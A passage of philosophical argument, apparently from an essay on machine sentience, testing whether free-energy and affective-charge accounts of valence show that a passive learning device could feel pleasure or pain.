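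Joffily and Coricelli present their formula as a definition, meant to reconcile the principle that organisms minimise free energy with the older idea that people approach pleasure and avoid pain. Defining a word for use in a model doesn't establish that a toothache is a rise in free energy. Similarly, if someone defined valence as falling free energy and concluded that every learning program has valence, they would not yet have shown anything about how programs feel.

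Solms and colleagues argue for a link between valence and choice, which supports the link better than a definition could. Philosophers have long imagined two people whose experiences of red and green are swapped but who behave identically. Solms and colleagues reply that pleasure and pain could not be swapped without changing behavior, because a creature that enjoyed suffocating would make choices that soon killed it. They concede that this argument only limits what an affect can feel like *if* it is conscious.

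The argument is persuasive for creatures that choose, but it doesn't apply to the passive learner. Swapping the learner's pleasure and pain would have no consequences, because it has no choices for its feelings to influence. So the argument gives no reason to think that the learner feels pleasure rather than pain, or that it feels nothing. Its builder couldn't tell from its behaviour whether they had made a pleasure generator or a pain generator.

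Experiments on people also can't easily show whether pleasure is identical to affective charge or only reliably connected to it. Every participant has a body and a lifetime of planning, so happiness ratings that rose and fell with affective charge would support both views. An identity also has to hold without exception. If the rats that lost nearly all their dopamine enjoyed sugar without any rise in confidence, or if someone can be content while nothing is improving, then affective charge is at most one source of pleasure, and a generator that lacked it might have pleasure from another source.

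Even if affective charge accounted for every human pleasure, it might be only one way to produce pleasure. Solms accepted something similar when he compared feelings with legs, which are not the only way to move. To rule out pleasure in any device that works differently, a theory needs a reason why nothing else could produce it, and agreement with human data isn't such a reason.

Balduzzi says his hypothesis fails if damage hurts without producing a signal, if the strength of a feeling doesn't rise with the size of v, or if some system feels negative valence as good. Researchers could test the first two in people. The hypothesis also fails if a system that doesn't sustain itself has valence. His claim that no such system has valence rules out most pleasure generators. But a device that never acts could not report its pleasure, so it could not provide evidence against that claim even if the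 claim were false.
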